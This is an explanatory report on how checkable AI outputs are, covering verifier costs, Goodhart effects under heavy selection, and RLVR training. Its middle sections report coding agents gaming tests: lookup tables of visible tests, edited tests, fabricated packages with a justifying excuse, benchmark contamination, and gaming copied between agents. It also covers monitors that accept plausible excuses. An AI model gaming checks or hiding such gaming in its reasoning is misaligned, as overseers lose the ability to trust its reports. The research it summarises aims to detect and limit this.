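The Erdős conjectures are a fairly good test. They roughly meet the first four conditions but give no credit for partial progress. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each of 68 conjectures, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and the other four, including Claude Fable 5.1, resolved none. With more attempts and larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra's total rose to five. An excellent checker was not enough for the older models, but the newest model's success is what Wei would predict if such problems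 are solved gradually.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

Wei accepts that some tasks take longer to check than to do. An essay, for example, can take longer to fact-check than to write. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes a moment, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

AI safety researchers have argued about whether checking work is generally easier than doing it, because this affects how much work people can safely hand over to AI. Everyday experience suggests that it is. Reviewing a paper takes less effort than writing one, and investigators often catch fraud with a fraction of the effort it took to commit.

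Sceptics reply that such examples come from problems chosen because they were easy to check. Their counterexample is that writing a program that eventually stops takes one line, but no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether it stops.

But nobody has to accept every possible program. A customer can reject any program that does not obviously stop, or ask for a proof along with it. Proof checkers work this way. Lean checks whether the submitted text is a proof, not whether the conjecture is true. The drawback is that this method also rejects correct answers that lack an adequate proof.

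Checking gets harder when the producer has a reason to hide a flaw, because the checker has to cover every input the producer might choose, while the producer needs only one that gets through. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one partly because reviewers are allowed to miss things. If missing an error carried a severe penalty, few people would feel competent to review. Writing a secure program can be easier than confirming that a stranger's program is secure, because the writer can stick to constructions that are simple to reason about.

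In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike argues that AI can help with this kind of checking too. People are bad at finding every subtle bug in a large body of code, but if a second model points to a suspected bug, judging whether it is real is much easier than finding it. For a security flaw, running the attack can show whether the flaw is real.

Leike's approach works well for confirming the flaws that the second model reports, but it cannot confirm that there are no others. One example is enough to show that a program has a flaw, whereas showing that it has none takes an argument about every possible input, which usually means a proof. So there is a good checker for reports of security flaws, but mostly not for claims that a program is secure.

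### The cost of a correct answer when a person reviews it

When an automatic checker is not accurate enough by itself, a person can review whatever it accepts. Let g be the cost of generating a candidate, c the cost of checking it automatically and h the cost of a human review. The checker accepts a share s of candidates, so reviews add s × h to the average cost of each candidate. If the reviewer makes no mistakes, a share a of all candidates end up as correct answers, and the loop needs 1/a candidates on average to get one. The average cost of a correct answer is therefore

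(g + c + s × h) / a

Take the test suite from the median example, with p = 0.2, t = 0.95 and f = 0.02, which gives a = 0.19 and s = 0.206. Suppose a candidate costs $0.50 to generate, $0.05 to check and $50 to review. With both the checker and the reviewer, a correct answer costs

(0.50 + 0.05 + 0.206 × 50) / 0.19 ≈ $57

With the reviewer alone, every candidate needs a review and one in five is right, so a correct answer costs (0.50 + 50) / 0.2, or about $250. With the checker alone, a correct answer costs 0.55 / 0.19, or about $3, but 8% of the accepted answers are wrong.

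Splitting the formula in two shows where the money goes:

(g + c) / a + h / (a/s)

The second term, the price of a review divided by the precision ceiling, makes up $54 of the $57. The ceiling cannot exceed 100%, so even a perfect checker would leave the cost above $50 as long as a person reviews every accepted answer. The checker saves more on harder tasks. If the model is right one time in a hundred, a correct answer costs about $210 with the checker and reviewer together, compared with about $5,000 with the reviewer alone.

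Whether to drop the review depends on how much damage a wrong answer does. Without review, this loop returns about 0.084 wrong answers for each right one. Review adds $54 to the cost of each right answer, so it pays for itself only if a wrong answer does more than about $640 of damage. A bug in a chart on an internal web page probably does less damage than that, but a bug in a payment system could easily do more.

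### Eleven kinds of task

The prices and times below are rough orders of magnitude for a single check. They don't include producing the candidate or building the checker.

| Task | Speed of a check | Price of a check | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proofs | Seconds to minutes | Cents or less | Whether the formal statement says what people meant |
| Code with tests | Seconds to minutes | Cents or less | Inputs that no test covers |
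| Speed optimisation | Seconds to hours | Cents to dollars | Other machines and other inputs |
| Mathematical constructions | Usually seconds | Cents or less | Errors in the custom checker; cannot show that nothing exists |
| Security flaws | Minutes to hours | Cents to tens of dollars | Flaws that nobody has found |
| Chip design | Hours to days in simulation, months in silicon | Dollars to thousands, then up to millions | Physical effects that the simulation leaves out |
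| Laboratory biology | Days to months | Hundreds of dollars upwards | Differences between cells in a dish and patients |
| Drug trials | Years | Tens of millions of dollars or more | Rare or late side effects |
| Long-range forecasts | Years to decades | Little, apart from the wait | Luck, because few forecasts have come due |
| Essays | Seconds for a model, hours for a person | Cents, or hours of pay | Persuasive errors; no agreed standard |
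| Research proposals | Seconds for a model, weeks for reviewers | Cents, or days of expert time | Whether the research would actually work |

The cost of finding a formal proof varies enormously, but checking one stays cheap. *VERITAS* (2026) describes a system that attempts 244 benchmark theorems for less than a cent each, using small models and about five rounds of Lean checks per theorem. *Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) describes successful runs on harder theorems that cost roughly $3 to $17. On the Erdős benchmark, 68 attempts at up to $300 each resolved two conjectures, at about $10,000 per conjecture. Including all the extra attempts, the total was more than $220,000 for five conjectures, or at least $44,000 each.

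Lean can still be too slow. The theorem-proving system in *h1* (2026) made 16 attempts at Erdős problem 125, and Lean ran out of time on every one, so all counted as failures. A model may also have a correct argument that it cannot write in Lean because Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, lacks standard results the argument uses. The system in *LeanMarathon* (2026) needed 8,513 lines of Lean to formalize one paper on an Erdős problem.

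Checking ordinary written proofs takes much more work. Adamczewski and Bloom describe the First Proof project, in which thirty expert referees reviewed 39 submissions, with two or three referees for each. The referees could judge novelty and clarity as well as correctness, but the organisers would have to repeat the effort for every new AI system.

Code with tests is easy to check, but the tests miss more errors than benchmark scores suggest. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, strengthened the tests for half of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. The new tests rejected 19.78% of the patches from leading agents that had passed the old ones, and the top score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. Earlier estimates were lower. In one study cited in *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026), an estimated 7.8% of passing patches were wrong, averaged over three systems.

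Even the stronger tests miss some errors. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) used written rules to recheck 30 patches that had passed both sets of tests, and found that three were wrong. Each of the three failed on an input that the official fix handled and no test had tried. The sample is small, but the result fits the pattern that each closer look finds more wrong patches.

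In speed optimisation, the checker can rank every version that passes the tests by its run time. If run times vary by 5%, telling a 1% improvement from luck takes about 200 timings of each version, while a threefold speedup is obvious after very few. The gain may also disappear on a different machine.

Mathematical constructions are objects that are hard to find but easy to test, such as a graph with certain properties. Adamczewski and Bloom chose formal proofs for their benchmark partly because checkers for constructions had caused trouble. One earlier benchmark, *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, has a separate checking program for each problem. In July 2026 its makers removed two problems because the checkers did not identify correct solutions reliably enough. They also estimate that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution of the required form, so a loop would search forever on those.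 Another benchmark, *HorizonMath*, accepts a proposed formula if it matches a known value to many digits, which is strong evidence but not a proof.

In security research, how well a result can be checked depends heavily on whether it can be run. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that Claude Mythos Preview found for about $100,000 each. One halves the effective key length of HAWK, a digital signature scheme that was then a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years. Claude took 60 hours to find, develop and verify the attack, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not a specialist in the area.

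For HAWK-256, the smallest version, the attack cuts the expected work from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. It runs in about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server, according to The Hacker News (2026). Anyone can test it by picking a random key and checking whether the program recovers it, for perhaps a few tens of dollars of computing. The larger keys are still too strong to break, so the claim that they are weaker than expected can't be tested this way and rests on mathematical analysis.

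The other attack was on a version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, weakened to seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten. It is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier attack, but nobody can run it because it would need 2¹⁰⁵ messages encrypted under the secret key. Claude found the attack in about a week. Two researchers who were not cryptographers then took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct, though specialists might have been quicker.

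HAWK also shows that a check can take far longer than Wei's few seconds and still be good enough for a search. One server could have run the full attack only about sixteen times in those 60 hours. Training a model usually takes thousands of checks or more, but a search for a single attack may need only a few full tests at the end.

In chip design, engineers can often prove that a simplified circuit gives the same outputs as the original, and simulators estimate its speed and power use. These checks suit automated search, and Google's AlphaEvolve has simplified circuits in the company's AI chips. The final check is to manufacture the chip, which takes months, so a mistake that goes undetected in simulation is very expensive.

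Laboratory biology has no equally good simulator for most questions. Cells grow slowly, so an experiment often takes days or weeks. Robots can run more experiments in parallel but cannot make each one much faster. Results also vary between batches and laboratories, and a molecule that works on cells may not work in patients.

Drug trials are slower still. Insilico Medicine used AI to design rentosertib, a drug for the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026) reports that the company's record times for getting from nothing to a candidate drug are 9 to 18 months. Its chief executive said that after that, development moves at the same pace as everyone else's.

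In July 2026, Insilico announced the start of its Phase 3 trial, the large trial meant to support approval. The trial will follow 320 patients for 52 weeks each at about 50 sites. The company expects to enrol the last patient by November 2028, have initial results by December 2029 and win approval by September 2030 if all goes well. Finding patients is expected to take more than two of those years, and better drug design doesn't shorten that search.

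Insilico Medicine (2026) reports that in an earlier, shorter trial, lung capacity rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres over 12 weeks in the group taking 60 milligrams once a day. That is encouraging, but it does not show whether the benefit lasts a year. Phase 3 could also miss rare harms. If the drug seriously harmed one patient in a thousand, there would be a 73% chance of seeing no such case among 320 people, even if all of them took it.

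Under the usual statistical threshold, a useless drug has about a 2.5% chance of passing a trial like this by luck. That false-pass rate is slightly worse than the test suite's in the median example, and the trial costs enormously more. The rate is tolerable because earlier trials have already removed many bad candidates, so drugs that reach Phase 3 are much more likely to work than a random molecule.

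A long-range forecast takes almost no work to score once the date arrives. But checking whether events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, rather than 60%, takes about 80 forecasts that have come due, and more if the events are related. For ten-year forecasts, the results arrive a decade later, when nobody uses the model that made the forecasts any more. Asking about past events is faster, but the model may have read what happened.

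A person or a model with a search engine can look up the checkable claims in an essay one at a time. Competent readers disagree about whether an essay is good, though, so there may be no right answer for a judge to find. A model judge can still help remove clearly bad drafts. Using one to choose the best of a thousand is much riskier because model judges are biased toward long answers.

Models are also poor at judging research proposals. SoundnessBench, a benchmark by Chen and colleagues, contains 1,099 proposals reconstructed from papers submitted to a machine learning conference, along with reviewers' soundness scores. Twelve leading models were too optimistic about the proposals, and Chen and colleagues concluded that the models could not yet be relied on as a first filter. The reviewers' scores are themselves only opinions, and finding out whether a proposal would produce useful results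 requires doing the research.

### Making a task checkable in advance

Some tasks become easy to check if someone does the hard part beforehand. Wei's examples are writing an answer key for a mathematics competition and test cases for a programming exercise. Sometimes preparation makes only some answers easy to check. If the task is to name a Dutch footballer, a list of famous ones covers many answers, but the checker still has to look up any name that is not on it.

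Preparing a checker saves money if people use it often enough. In the earlier cost example, adding the checker cut the cost of a reviewed answer from about $250 to $57. If the tests cost $5,000 to write, they pay for themselves after 26 correct answers. For a one-off task, having a person read the candidates might be cheaper.

Loops often use checks that other people built. HAWK's designers published the small version as a challenge for others to attack, so Claude had a target on which it could demonstrate success. For 50 of the 68 Erdős conjectures, Adamczewski and Bloom took the Lean statements from Formal Conjectures, an open-source library that Google DeepMind maintains. For the other 18, they used an automatic translation system, and Bloom reviewed each result. Every later model can use the same statements without further work, whereas referees would have to review each new model's First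 Proof answers.

AI can do some of the preparation. To strengthen the SWE-bench tests, Yu and colleagues' system looked for code that the existing tests did not reach and wrote plausible but wrong patches to reveal what those tests would miss. Someone still has to check that the new tests are right. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, AI agents applied the written rules for deciding which patches were correct, but the three authors also checked the labels, dividing all 90 patches among themselves.

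A prepared answer can also stop being useful for testing models. Once someone publishes a proof of one of the Erdős conjectures, later models may be trained on it, and solving that conjecture will no longer show that a model can do new mathematics. Adamczewski and Bloom suggest dropping such conjectures when comparing models, so the set shrinks as proofs are published.

Simulators are the usual substitute when the real check is slow, as in chip design. Building a simulator and finding its errors both require real-world measurements. In medicine, those measurements come largely from the same slow trials that a simulator would replace. Insilico plans to collect data on patients' proteins during the rentosertib trial to learn how the drug works and to look for other diseases it might treat. If that succeeds, a trial lasting more than three years will also provide data for quicker checks on the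 company's next drug candidates.

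## How heavy selection exploits a checker's mistakes

A checker that is accurate on ordinary candidates can be much less accurate on the ones a loop selects. A candidate can score highly because it is good or because the checker overrated it, so picking the highest score favours overrated candidates as well as good ones. The false-accept rate in the success formula can therefore rise when the loop searches for whatever scores best, even if the checker stays the same.

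### Why the winner's score is too high

Suppose a candidate's score is the sum of its true quality and an error:

score = true quality + error

Suppose a candidate's score is the sum of its true quality and the checker's error, and that these are independent and both standard normal (a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1). The errors average zero over all candidates, so the checker would appear unbiased in a trial on random candidates. But the best-scoring of 100 candidates has an average score of 3.55. Quality and error vary by the same amount, so each contributes half of that. The winner's true quality is therefore 1.77 on average, and its score overstates this by an average of 1.77. With 10,000 candidates, both figures rise to 2.72.

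The extra candidates still help, but a hundredfold increase adds only 0.95 to true quality. Choosing on true quality itself would have given 2.51 and 3.85. For normal errors of any size, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the share of an above-average score that reflects real quality:

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

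If the errors had a third of the spread, that share would be 90%. The best of 100 would then have a true quality of 2.38, and its score would be only 0.26 too high.

The outlook is worse if a few errors are enormous. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines heavy-tailed errors, in which extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. It proves that if such errors are independent of quality, and extreme quality is sufficiently rarer than extreme error, raising the pass mark eventually brings the average true quality of accepted candidates back down to that of all candidates. This happens because an extreme score almost always comes from one enormous error, which is as likely to fall on a poor candidate as on a good one. If extreme errors are rare enough and quality has no upper limit, the average true quality of accepted candidates instead keeps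 rising with the pass mark.

A single bug can cause much of this damage. Suppose one candidate in a thousand triggers a bug that adds 20 points to its score, whatever its quality. The highest-scoring of 100 candidates then has an expected true quality of 1.61 instead of 1.77. With 1,000 candidates, the expected quality falls to 0.97 instead of 2.29, because 63% of the time at least one candidate triggers the bug, and one that does is then selected. A developer who tried the checker on 100 random candidates would have a 90% chance of missing the bug.

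Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, which score answers by predicting what people would prefer. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, though one set of results on random text was ambiguous. This is mildly reassuring about accidental errors, but it is much weaker evidence about an agent that can read the tests, find a bug and exploit it.

### Scores that rise while quality falls

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured this effect on learned checkers. They used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of human judges, because paying people to judge every answer would have cost too much. Using the large model's preference labels, they trained smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion weights. They then optimised answers for a small model's score and used the large model to check whether the answers had really improved. The large model's score rose at first and later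 fell.

They optimised in two ways. One was to take the best of n answers. The other was reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Two curves fit the true score:

best of n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the distribution of answers has moved from its starting point. It is about 1.9 for the best of 100 answers and 3.2 for the best of 60,000. The constant α describes the early gains, and β describes how quickly the checker's errors cancel them. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose its form using results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the decline began later.

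Independent, normally distributed errors cannot make true quality fall, because with such errors true quality always rises with the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model.

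These curves come from models of the GPT-3 generation. Gao and colleagues warned that their models were too weak to manipulate a checker deliberately, and that the curves might no longer hold once models could. Coding agents are now capable of this kind of deliberate manipulation.

### Programs that pass the tests they can see

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. Each agent received a written specification and a set of visible tests, and could revise its program until it passed them. A second set of tests stayed hidden. For a database, the visible tests might cover joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test would combine both in one query. The hidden tests add no requirements beyond the specification, so a program that meets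 the specification should pass both sets.

Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, but their pass rates on the hidden tests varied widely. The gap between the two pass rates grew with the size of the task. The 90th-percentile gap, which one run in ten exceeds, grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks above 25,000 lines. Size explains only about a fifth of the variation, so some small tasks also went badly.

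In the most blatant case, an agent working on a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions, produced a 2,900-line lookup table of the visible test programs and their expected outputs. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept the lookup table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

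Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, the agent built each feature separately and the features failed when combined. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Much of the gap between visible and hidden test results is unfinished work that the visible tests missed, so Zhao and colleagues' term for the whole gap, reward hacking, is too broad. Both kinds of failure mislead someone who relies on the visible tests.

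More searching did not close the gap, and for some agents it grew. In an earlier study, which Zhao and colleagues include as an appendix, agents tried to speed up small pieces of code for graphics chips. In 73.8% of cases, the code ran faster by itself but did not speed up the training of a full model. The gap between apparent and real success in that study widened from 26.4 points after ten steps to 57.8 after a hundred.

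### Tasks with no honest solution

It is often hard to tell whether a program that passes is gaming the tests or merely incomplete. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, removed the ambiguity by changing tests so that they contradicted the specification. For the median function, such a test would require the median of 3, 1, 2 to be 3. They told models to follow the specification and to stop if a test was wrong, so any model whose program passed had broken the instructions. They made 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 from a set of programming contest problems, each in two versions. One version altered a single expected result, and the other added a test that contradicted an existing one.

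GPT-5 passed 76% of the software tasks with one altered result and 54% of those with contradictory tests, but only 2.9% of the contest problems with one altered result. Some models mostly edited the tests, while others wrote code that recognised the test cases or interfered with the comparison of results. Letting models resubmit after a failure raised honest success on the original software tasks from 80% to 83% on average, and gaming on those with contradictory tests from 33% to 38%.

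In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, a student report from Uppsala University, Matter (2026) asked agents to set up software that needed a package they had no legitimate way to obtain. The tests could pass only if the agent invented a replacement or changed the tests. Agents using Qwen3.5 Plus and an existing set-up system, SetupX, did one or the other in all 16 runs without a rule against it and in 15 of 24 runs with one. Some mentioned the rule and broke it in the same step. One agent described its fake package as "the expected environment setup, not a test workaround".

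### Gaming that spreads between agents

When agents in a loop reuse each other's work, one gamed result can become a template for the next. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small open models on hard contest problems, using a test program with known weaknesses. The models learned to make the program report a pass for wrong answers. The researchers then gave other agents passing code from these models as examples for new problems.

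With ten examples from one of the small models, Claude Opus 4.7 used the trick in 84.9% of its answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 76.5%, Claude Opus 5 in 17.4% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. Hu and colleagues suggest that the trick spread easily because it looked like reusable test set-up code. But when GPT-5.5's first attempt failed and it received the error messages, it went on to use the trick in 24.9% of those runs.

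They also derived when gaming spreads along a chain of agents, each learning from the previous one's passing answers. While gamed answers are still rare, their share multiplies at each link by

R = k × θ / u

where k is the number of examples, θ is the chance that an agent copies the trick when exactly one example contains it, and u is its chance of success when none does. With five examples and a 6% chance of copying, R is 0.5 for an agent that succeeds honestly 60% of the time, so gaming dies out. If honest success falls to 20%, R is 1.5 and gaming spreads. Hard problems are therefore riskier, because there are fewer honest answers to dilute the gamed ones. In some chains on hard problems, gaming continued to grow after the original model had left, and the comments justifying it became more persuasive.

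### Agents that train other models

Gaming matters especially for self-improvement when the result is a new model. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten hours on one H100 chip to train a small language model for a particular benchmark. The agents could choose the data and methods but were not allowed to train on the benchmark's questions or submit a different model.

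The models trained by the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 23.2% on average, compared with 7.5% for the untrained models and 51.1% for the versions their developers had trained. The untrained models scored 18.1% when just shown a few worked examples. Agents did better on narrow targets. One trained a version of Google's Gemma to score 89% on a test of calling software functions, where Google's own general-purpose version scored 67%.

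In a later audit of several agents, a language-model judge flagged 23 runs by five agents for training on benchmark material. Opus 4.6 was flagged in 12 of its 84 runs, and in one it had renamed functions in a way that obscured the copying. Gemini 3.1 Pro had no flagged runs. Kimi K2.5 submitted a ready-made model after its own training attempts failed. Flagged runs received the untrained model's score, so the headline results exclude any gains from the gaming that the judge caught.

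Some violations may have been mistakes. One benchmark's files included a section labelled as training data that contained the test questions, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly used it. In another run, the same model noted a ban on using an outside service to generate data, then used the service hours later. Rank and colleagues think the ban was probably no longer in the text the model could see.

### Numerical checks in mathematics

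A mathematical search can exploit approximations in its checker. Suppose a problem requires a function that is never negative, and the checker tests it at a thousand points. A function that dips below zero only between those points will pass. If the dips also improve the score, a long search will tend to find them.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, ran similar searches on 67 problems with AlphaEvolve. In this system, a language model rewrites programs and an evaluator scores them. Many of the programs were themselves search routines with a fixed time limit, so one call to the model could produce millions of candidates to test. This saves money, but it also puts the evaluator under far more selection pressure than you would expect from the number of model calls. Georgiev and colleagues concluded that the choice of verifier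 is critical to the results.

A loose numerical check is still useful if an exact one follows. For a problem about sets that contain a line in every direction, AlphaEvolve found a general construction, another AI system proved it correct, and a third wrote the proof in Lean. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) describes a similar division of labour, in which mathematicians design the scoring and supply the final proofs.

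### Defences and their limits

Held-out tests give an estimate that selection has not yet inflated. In the normal example, a second checker with independent errors would give the best of 100 an average score of 1.77, which matches its true quality. But if developers rescore all 100 and pick the winner on the new score, the bias returns. A hidden test set therefore becomes less reliable as developers keep selecting on it, even if no agent ever reads it. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, gaming fell to nearly zero, but models also solved fewer of the ordinary tasks because they had less to work from. Making the tests read-only restored performance on the ordinary tasks and stopped models from editing the tests, but models could still recognise the test cases.

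Isolated scoring protects the checker from the program it is testing. Hu and colleagues ran each program in a separate process and compared the outputs from outside, which blocked all three tricks they were studying. Some models still wrote the expected answers to known tests into their code, so isolation works best with tests that the agent cannot obtain.

A stricter specification can help if it also covers what to do when the task is impossible. On contest problems with contradictory tests, Zhong and colleagues cut GPT-5's rate of gaming from 92% to 1% by telling it to stop and explain any faulty test. On software tasks, similar wording reduced the rate only from 66% to 54%. Letting GPT-5 end the task and ask for a person lowered the rate to 9%, but the same option helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1.

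Matter found that a reporting tool alone changed nothing, because neither model he tested used it. When he also explicitly banned replacements and made the run stop automatically after a report, neither model fabricated a package in 16 runs. That is a large improvement on 16 out of 16, but it is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 17%. The same measures failed in another system, Repo2Run, until Matter replaced its prompt and removed a repeated reminder to pass the tests.

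Adding visible tests is less dependable. When Zhao and colleagues added tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on one database task but grew by 25 points on the C compiler. The database task had only 11 hidden tests, so its improvement amounts to roughly three more passes.

Using several checkers helps to the extent that they make different mistakes. If the loop averages two scores with independent standard normal errors, the highest-scoring of 100 candidates has a true quality of 2.05, which its score overstates by 1.02. If the errors have a correlation of 0.4, the true quality falls to 1.92 and the overstatement rises to 1.35. Hu and colleagues found that separate reviewing agents blocked most gamed code, but most of the agents accepted more of it when told that the tests had passed. The agents also rejected some genuine solutions. In Zhong and colleagues' tests,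 language-model monitors caught 86% to 89% of gaming on contest problems but only 42% to 65% on software tasks, partly because they accepted plausible excuses.

Asking an agent to review its own progress is even weaker. In Zhao and colleagues' earlier study, these reviews reduced gaming on graphics-chip code only at some settings. On a second set of tasks, gaming was more common when the agent reviewed every apparent improvement (64.8%) than when it didn't (44.1%).

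Periodic human audits can find failures that nobody thought to test for, but small audits often miss rare ones. If one accepted result in a hundred is gamed, a random audit of 50 has about a 60% chance of finding none. An audit of 300 reduces that to 5%. Auditors can start with sudden jumps in score, and they should read the code as well as the agent's account of it. For two of the small models that Hu and colleagues trained, the written reasoning hid or disguised nearly every gamed answer.

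Even close supervision can miss errors that the tests don't cover. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 186,000-line C compiler under continuous human guidance, checked against a respected suite of more than 900 programs. The compiler passed 97.8% of Zhao and colleagues' visible tests and 83.3% of their hidden ones. In nearly all the failures, it accepted invalid programs that it should have rejected, which the original suite did not test for.

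### What newer models do better

Newer models can finish more of the work without exploiting the checker's mistakes. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 36.5% when training one of the small models from PostTrainBench, compared with 44.8% for the developer's version. In SpecBench, stronger models had smaller gaps because they passed more hidden tests.

Progress is less clear when honest work is not enough. Claude Opus 5 copied gamed examples much less often than Opus 4.7 on its first attempt, but after a failed attempt and error messages, it used the trick in 44.4% of the remaining runs, compared with 17.9% for Opus 4.7. The two percentages cover different sets of problems because the models did not fail on the same ones. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) found that confirmed violations on five agent benchmarks generally became more common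 with successive models before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Those rates reflect how many loopholes each benchmark left open as well as the models' honesty.

*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) tested coding models in November on new, hard software problems, in an environment built to prevent leaks. The tests did not include GPT or Qwen models. Nearly every model tested looked for an existing copy of the answer instead of working it out, mostly on the hardest problems. The paper attributes this habit to training in environments where the models could find the answer.

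## Training a model on the answers that passed

Training a model on answers that passed makes it more likely to repeat whatever the checker accepted. This can turn one good answer into a lasting improvement. For example, a model trained on a median function that sorts a copy of the caller's list becomes slightly more likely to copy lists before sorting them in other programs. Training can also teach a model to look for leaked answers in the same way. The checkers in this section are all external, such as answer keys and test suites.

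### Imitating the right answers

The simplest method is to train the model to imitate its accepted answers. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) did this with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, on questions that came with an answer key. Given a few worked examples, GPT-J wrote out its reasoning and an answer for each question. A program kept the attempts whose answers matched the key, and the researchers trained GPT-J to reproduce them, reasoning included. The trained model then attempted the questions again, and its accepted attempts became the next training set. Each round of training restarted from the original GPT-J to avoid overfitting, so improvements carried over only through the training data.

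On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, accuracy rose from 36.6% to 68.8%. Training GPT-J to answer without reasoning reached only 60.0%, even though that method used every training question and the loop used about 70%.

The model learns nothing from questions it gets wrong, so it stops improving once it can solve no new ones. To get around this, Zelikman and colleagues showed GPT-J the right answer to each failed question and asked for reasoning that led to it. They then trained it on that reasoning as if there had been no hint. This raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA to 72.5%, close to the 73.0% of a GPT-3 model that was thirty times larger and answered directly. On school mathematics the hints barely helped, raising accuracy from 10.1% to 10.7%.

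In a separate test on addition without hints, GPT-J generally did badly at adding numbers of a given length until it could add numbers one digit shorter. Success on easier problems made harder ones possible, as a self-improving loop requires. But the model must already solve some problems correctly for the loop to start, and GPT-2, which is older and smaller, was too weak for that even on addition.

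### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Training a model to imitate accepted answers makes no use of the failed ones. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses both, making passing answers more likely and failing answers less likely. A well-known example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how DeepSeek trained it from a base model, which has learned only to continue text, without any worked reasoning to imitate. DeepSeek computed the reward with fixed rules, by comparing answers with a key, running code and checking the output's format.

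In each round, the model writes a group of answers to the same question, and the checker gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. The training program then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training adjusts the model's weights to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, usually with a limit on how much one update can change the model. The updated model then answers the next batch of questions.

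*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced this method as group relative policy optimization. Earlier methods trained a second network to estimate how well the model would do. *Part I* (2025) explains that comparing answers within a group makes that network unnecessary.

Suppose two answers in a group of eight pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each passing answer has an advantage of

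(1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ 1.73

and each failing answer has

(0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58

The total positive weight on the two passes equals the total negative weight on the six failures. Every word in an answer gets that answer's advantage, so if a solution contains a mistaken step but still reaches the right number, training reinforces the mistake too.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes a large weight. The only passing answer in a group of sixteen has an advantage of 3.87. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the division favours questions that the model gets nearly all right or nearly all wrong.

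The division can also magnify trivial differences. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model that its developers rewarded for brevity and style as well as correctness. Suppose eight answers are all correct and one loses 0.01 points for being too long. Dividing by the standard deviation gives that answer an advantage of −2.65, the same as if it were the only one to fail. Cursor therefore left out the division.

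### Groups that teach nothing

If all eight answers fail, every reward equals the mean of 0. Every advantage is then 0 (training programs add a tiny number to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero), so the question contributes nothing to the update. The same happens when all eight pass, but that matters less because the model can already answer the question.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the probability that a group contains both a pass and a failure. For a question that the model gets right with probability p, and a group of G independent answers, it is

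1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

| Chance an answer is right (p) | Group of 8 | Group of 16 | Group of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 15% | 47% |
| 10% | 57% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If each answer has a 1% chance of passing, a group of sixteen contains a passing answer only 15% of the time, so the model has to generate about 108 answers on average for each group it can learn from. Training is therefore most efficient on moderately difficult problems.

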